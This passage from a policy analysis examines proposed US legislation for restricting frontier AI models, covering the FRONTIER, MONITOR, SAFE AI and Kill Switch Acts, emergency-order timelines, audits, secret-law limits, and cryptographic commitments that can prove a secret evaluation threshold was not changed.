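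Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and they would have to do so by public regulation after inviting comments. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. Officials would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish their conclusion.

The bill's other standards are less predictable. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess their safety measures. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks when it applied for a licence, so two developers with similar models might face different tests. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would also exempt the assessment reports from the Freedom of Information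 Act. Each developer would receive its own report, but rivals and the public could not demand it.

Such phrases may not become clearer soon. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents count.

The bill's emergency powers are the closest substitute for the June letter. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each order must state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for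 lifting it. Anthropic's letter contained no such conditions, as far as press accounts show.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. Suppose that a developer receives a provisional order on day 0:

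1. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. It asks on day 1.
2. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by day 31. Before then the developer must receive all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, on day 38, unless a final order has replaced it. Had the developer waited until day 10 to ask, the order could have lasted until day 45, the maximum.
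4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

The developer would be in a better position at this hearing than Ralls was in court, because the hearing clause has no exception for classified evidence. Congress would probably have to decide how to apply the clause if the evidence included the logs of a secret test.

Under this bill, a federal court in Washington could hear a challenge to a final order and would have to set a timetable within ten days. Until a final order existed, no court could review a provisional one, except to decide whether the law itself is constitutional. The Secretary could therefore have imposed and lifted the 18-day restrictions on Fable 5 before Anthropic could ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough.

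The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, and give a reason for any redaction. Provisional orders would go only to the developer and congressional committees, so a customer such as Legion might lose a model for six weeks without being able to read the order. The bill also refers to methods the Secretary has published for making these findings, so its sponsors evidently expected some of the criteria to be public.

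One clause would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from using other laws to get around these limits in such cases. But the June letter relied on a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so an official who wrote a similar letter without mentioning catastrophe could argue that the clause did not apply.

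The Center for American Progress would close that gap by requiring disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. An override would be difficult because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can reverse executive decisions only by passing a law, which the President can veto. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, so it does not propose abolishing the power to do so.

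### Other bills and their status

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as effectively formalising the government's current approach. A licensing law would end the argument about whether reviews are voluntary and make it much easier for developers to demand a published standard. Their comparison does not cover whether the approval criteria would be public or how a developer could challenge a refusal in court. Without public criteria and a way to challenge refusals, licensing could be as unpredictable as the present reviews.

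The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, released for comment but not formally introduced. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the standards were among the delayed measures, officials could stop a model in the first year before any standard had been published to compare it with.

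Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company can check both figures, but it could not predict what officials would do after an incident.

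None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the bill's text was still unpublished a week later, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose their risk policies, test results or thresholds, a provision aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The revised version would keep state laws that offer more protection.

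This Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### Auditors, inspectors general and expiry dates

Much of the debate about independent checks concerns audits of AI developers rather than of the NSA. The auditors in the September accord will assess how safely the companies work. In the same month, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The organisations licensed under the FRONTIER Act would also examine developers. None of these auditors would find out whether the NSA had applied the same threshold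 to two rival companies.

Checking the government requires someone who can read classified files but does not answer to the people who wrote them. The NSA has its own inspector general, whose staff already have clearances. De Mooy suggests that if officials fail to publish the required reports, they should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures should end the framework's authority unless Congress renews it. However, inspectors general are not fully independent of the president, as Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

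The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so a president cannot dismiss its auditors. Its audits of secret standards for reactors, scanners and chemical plants found serious problems. A similar audit of model reviews could compare the scores, the threshold and the decisions for every model tested. To find a faulty test, the auditors would also need engineers who could rerun part of it. In the invented test, the totals would show a score of 14 networks against a threshold of 12, but not the passwords left on three of the networks.

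Audits take months, so they cannot help when a launch has been delayed. They also depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong, and employees are often the first to know. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises a concern about capacity, because the bill hardly sets up the office that must license the private assessors, read incident reports and review the thresholds, among many other tasks.

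Dakota Rudesill, a law professor who has studied secret law in all three branches of the US government, thinks abolishing it is unrealistic and proposes rules to contain it. In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), he argues that public law should override secret law and that there should be no secret criminal law. He also argues that the government should announce that it has made a secret rule, even if it withholds the content. Under his proposal, more than one body would review the rule, which would normally have an expiry date and a publication date.

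Expiry and publication dates suit AI thresholds unusually well. A threshold set in early 2026 describes a level of skill that many models will soon exceed, so there is less reason to hide it after a year. Publishing it then would let outsiders check past decisions and help developers predict new ones. In the invented example, a secret threshold left the outcome in doubt across a range of about 37 points. Suppose the threshold usually moves by about 5 points a year and officials publish last year's. Combining that movement with the developer's 8-point error about its own score gives √(8² + 5²), or about 9.4 points. The doubtful range then shrinks to about 24 points, close to the 21 that would remain if the current threshold were public.

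This proposal's weakness is that officials control the exceptions. If they can extend the secrecy whenever they say national security requires it, they may do so every year. Requiring a new written justification for each extension, with a copy to Congress, would at least create a record.

### Proving that a secret threshold did not change

Officials could also prove, without publishing a threshold, that they did not change it to catch a particular company. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues (2017), explains how an agency can show that it fixed its rule in advance and used the same one for everybody. The paper covers automated decisions in general, such as choosing whom to audit or search. Its main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left with a trusted person.

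The seal is a hash, a short string computed from a file using a public formula called a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work out a file from its hash except by guessing.

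For a threshold of 60, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Before it tests any models, the agency writes down the number 60 and generates a string of 64 random characters.
2. It joins the number and the string in a fixed format, computes the hash and publishes the hash with the date.
3. It tests models and designates those that score at least 60. The number and the random string stay secret.
4. A developer claims that officials lowered the threshold to catch its model. The agency gives the number and the random string to the judge in a closed procedure.
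5. A technical expert appointed by the judge computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the agency had settled on 60 by that date.

Suppose the agency had committed to 70 and later lowered the threshold to 60. To deceive the judge, it would have to find a random string that, combined with 60, gives the hash it published for 70. No known method could do this in a realistic amount of time.

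The random string is necessary because there are few possible thresholds. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the agency hashes only the number, anyone with a laptop can hash all 101 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. If each of the 64 random characters can take 16 values, there are 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible strings for each threshold, which is too many to try.

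If the agency committed only to the number, it could keep 60 and make the test easier to pass. It would also have to commit to the tasks and the scoring rules, which it can do by hashing the files that contain them. It must also publish only one commitment for each test, because an agency that published 101 hashes, one for each possible threshold, could later open whichever suited it.

Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, a technique for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The agency could commit to both a model's score and the threshold, then prove publicly that the score is at least as high as the threshold. The developer would not have to trust a judge to compare them. But the proof would not show that the score itself was correct. If a stray password had raised the score from 11 to 14, the agency could still prove that the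 model met a threshold of 12.

The method also depends on a hash function that nobody has broken. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency starting now would need a function it expects to stay secure for as long as a developer might sue.

Commitments do not make the criteria more foreseeable. The hash for a threshold of 60 looks just as random as the hash for 90, so a developer deciding what to train can learn nothing about the threshold from either. If the agency replaced the hash, the developer would know that something about the test had changed. This could help a developer that had already received an answer from officials, because an unchanged hash would confirm that the answer was still based on the current test.

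The table compares the main proposals. The last column concerns protection against officials who treat similar models differently or change the rule to suit a case.

| Proposal | Accessibility | Foreseeability | Protection from arbitrary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework, hide the tests (Cato Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology) | Good for the procedure and definitions | Limited unless the threshold or a range is public | Some, because outsiders can compare decisions with the text |
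| Five questions (De Mooy) | Good | Good if there is a public screen | Good: reasons, appeal and public figures |
| Advance determination with reliance | Only for the developer that asks | Good for the model submitted, limited for the next one | Some, if it binds every agency |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Good | Good for coverage, limited for emergency orders | Good, but court review comes after the provisional order |
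| Disclosure and court review of every restriction (Center for American Progress) | Only after a decision | Little | Good |
| Inspectors general and congressional auditors | None | None | Good if they are independent and have technical staff |
| Expiry and later publication (Rudesill) | Delayed | Some, from past thresholds | Some, because outsiders can check old decisions |
| Cryptographic commitment (Kroll and colleagues) | None | None | Proof that the test and threshold did not change |
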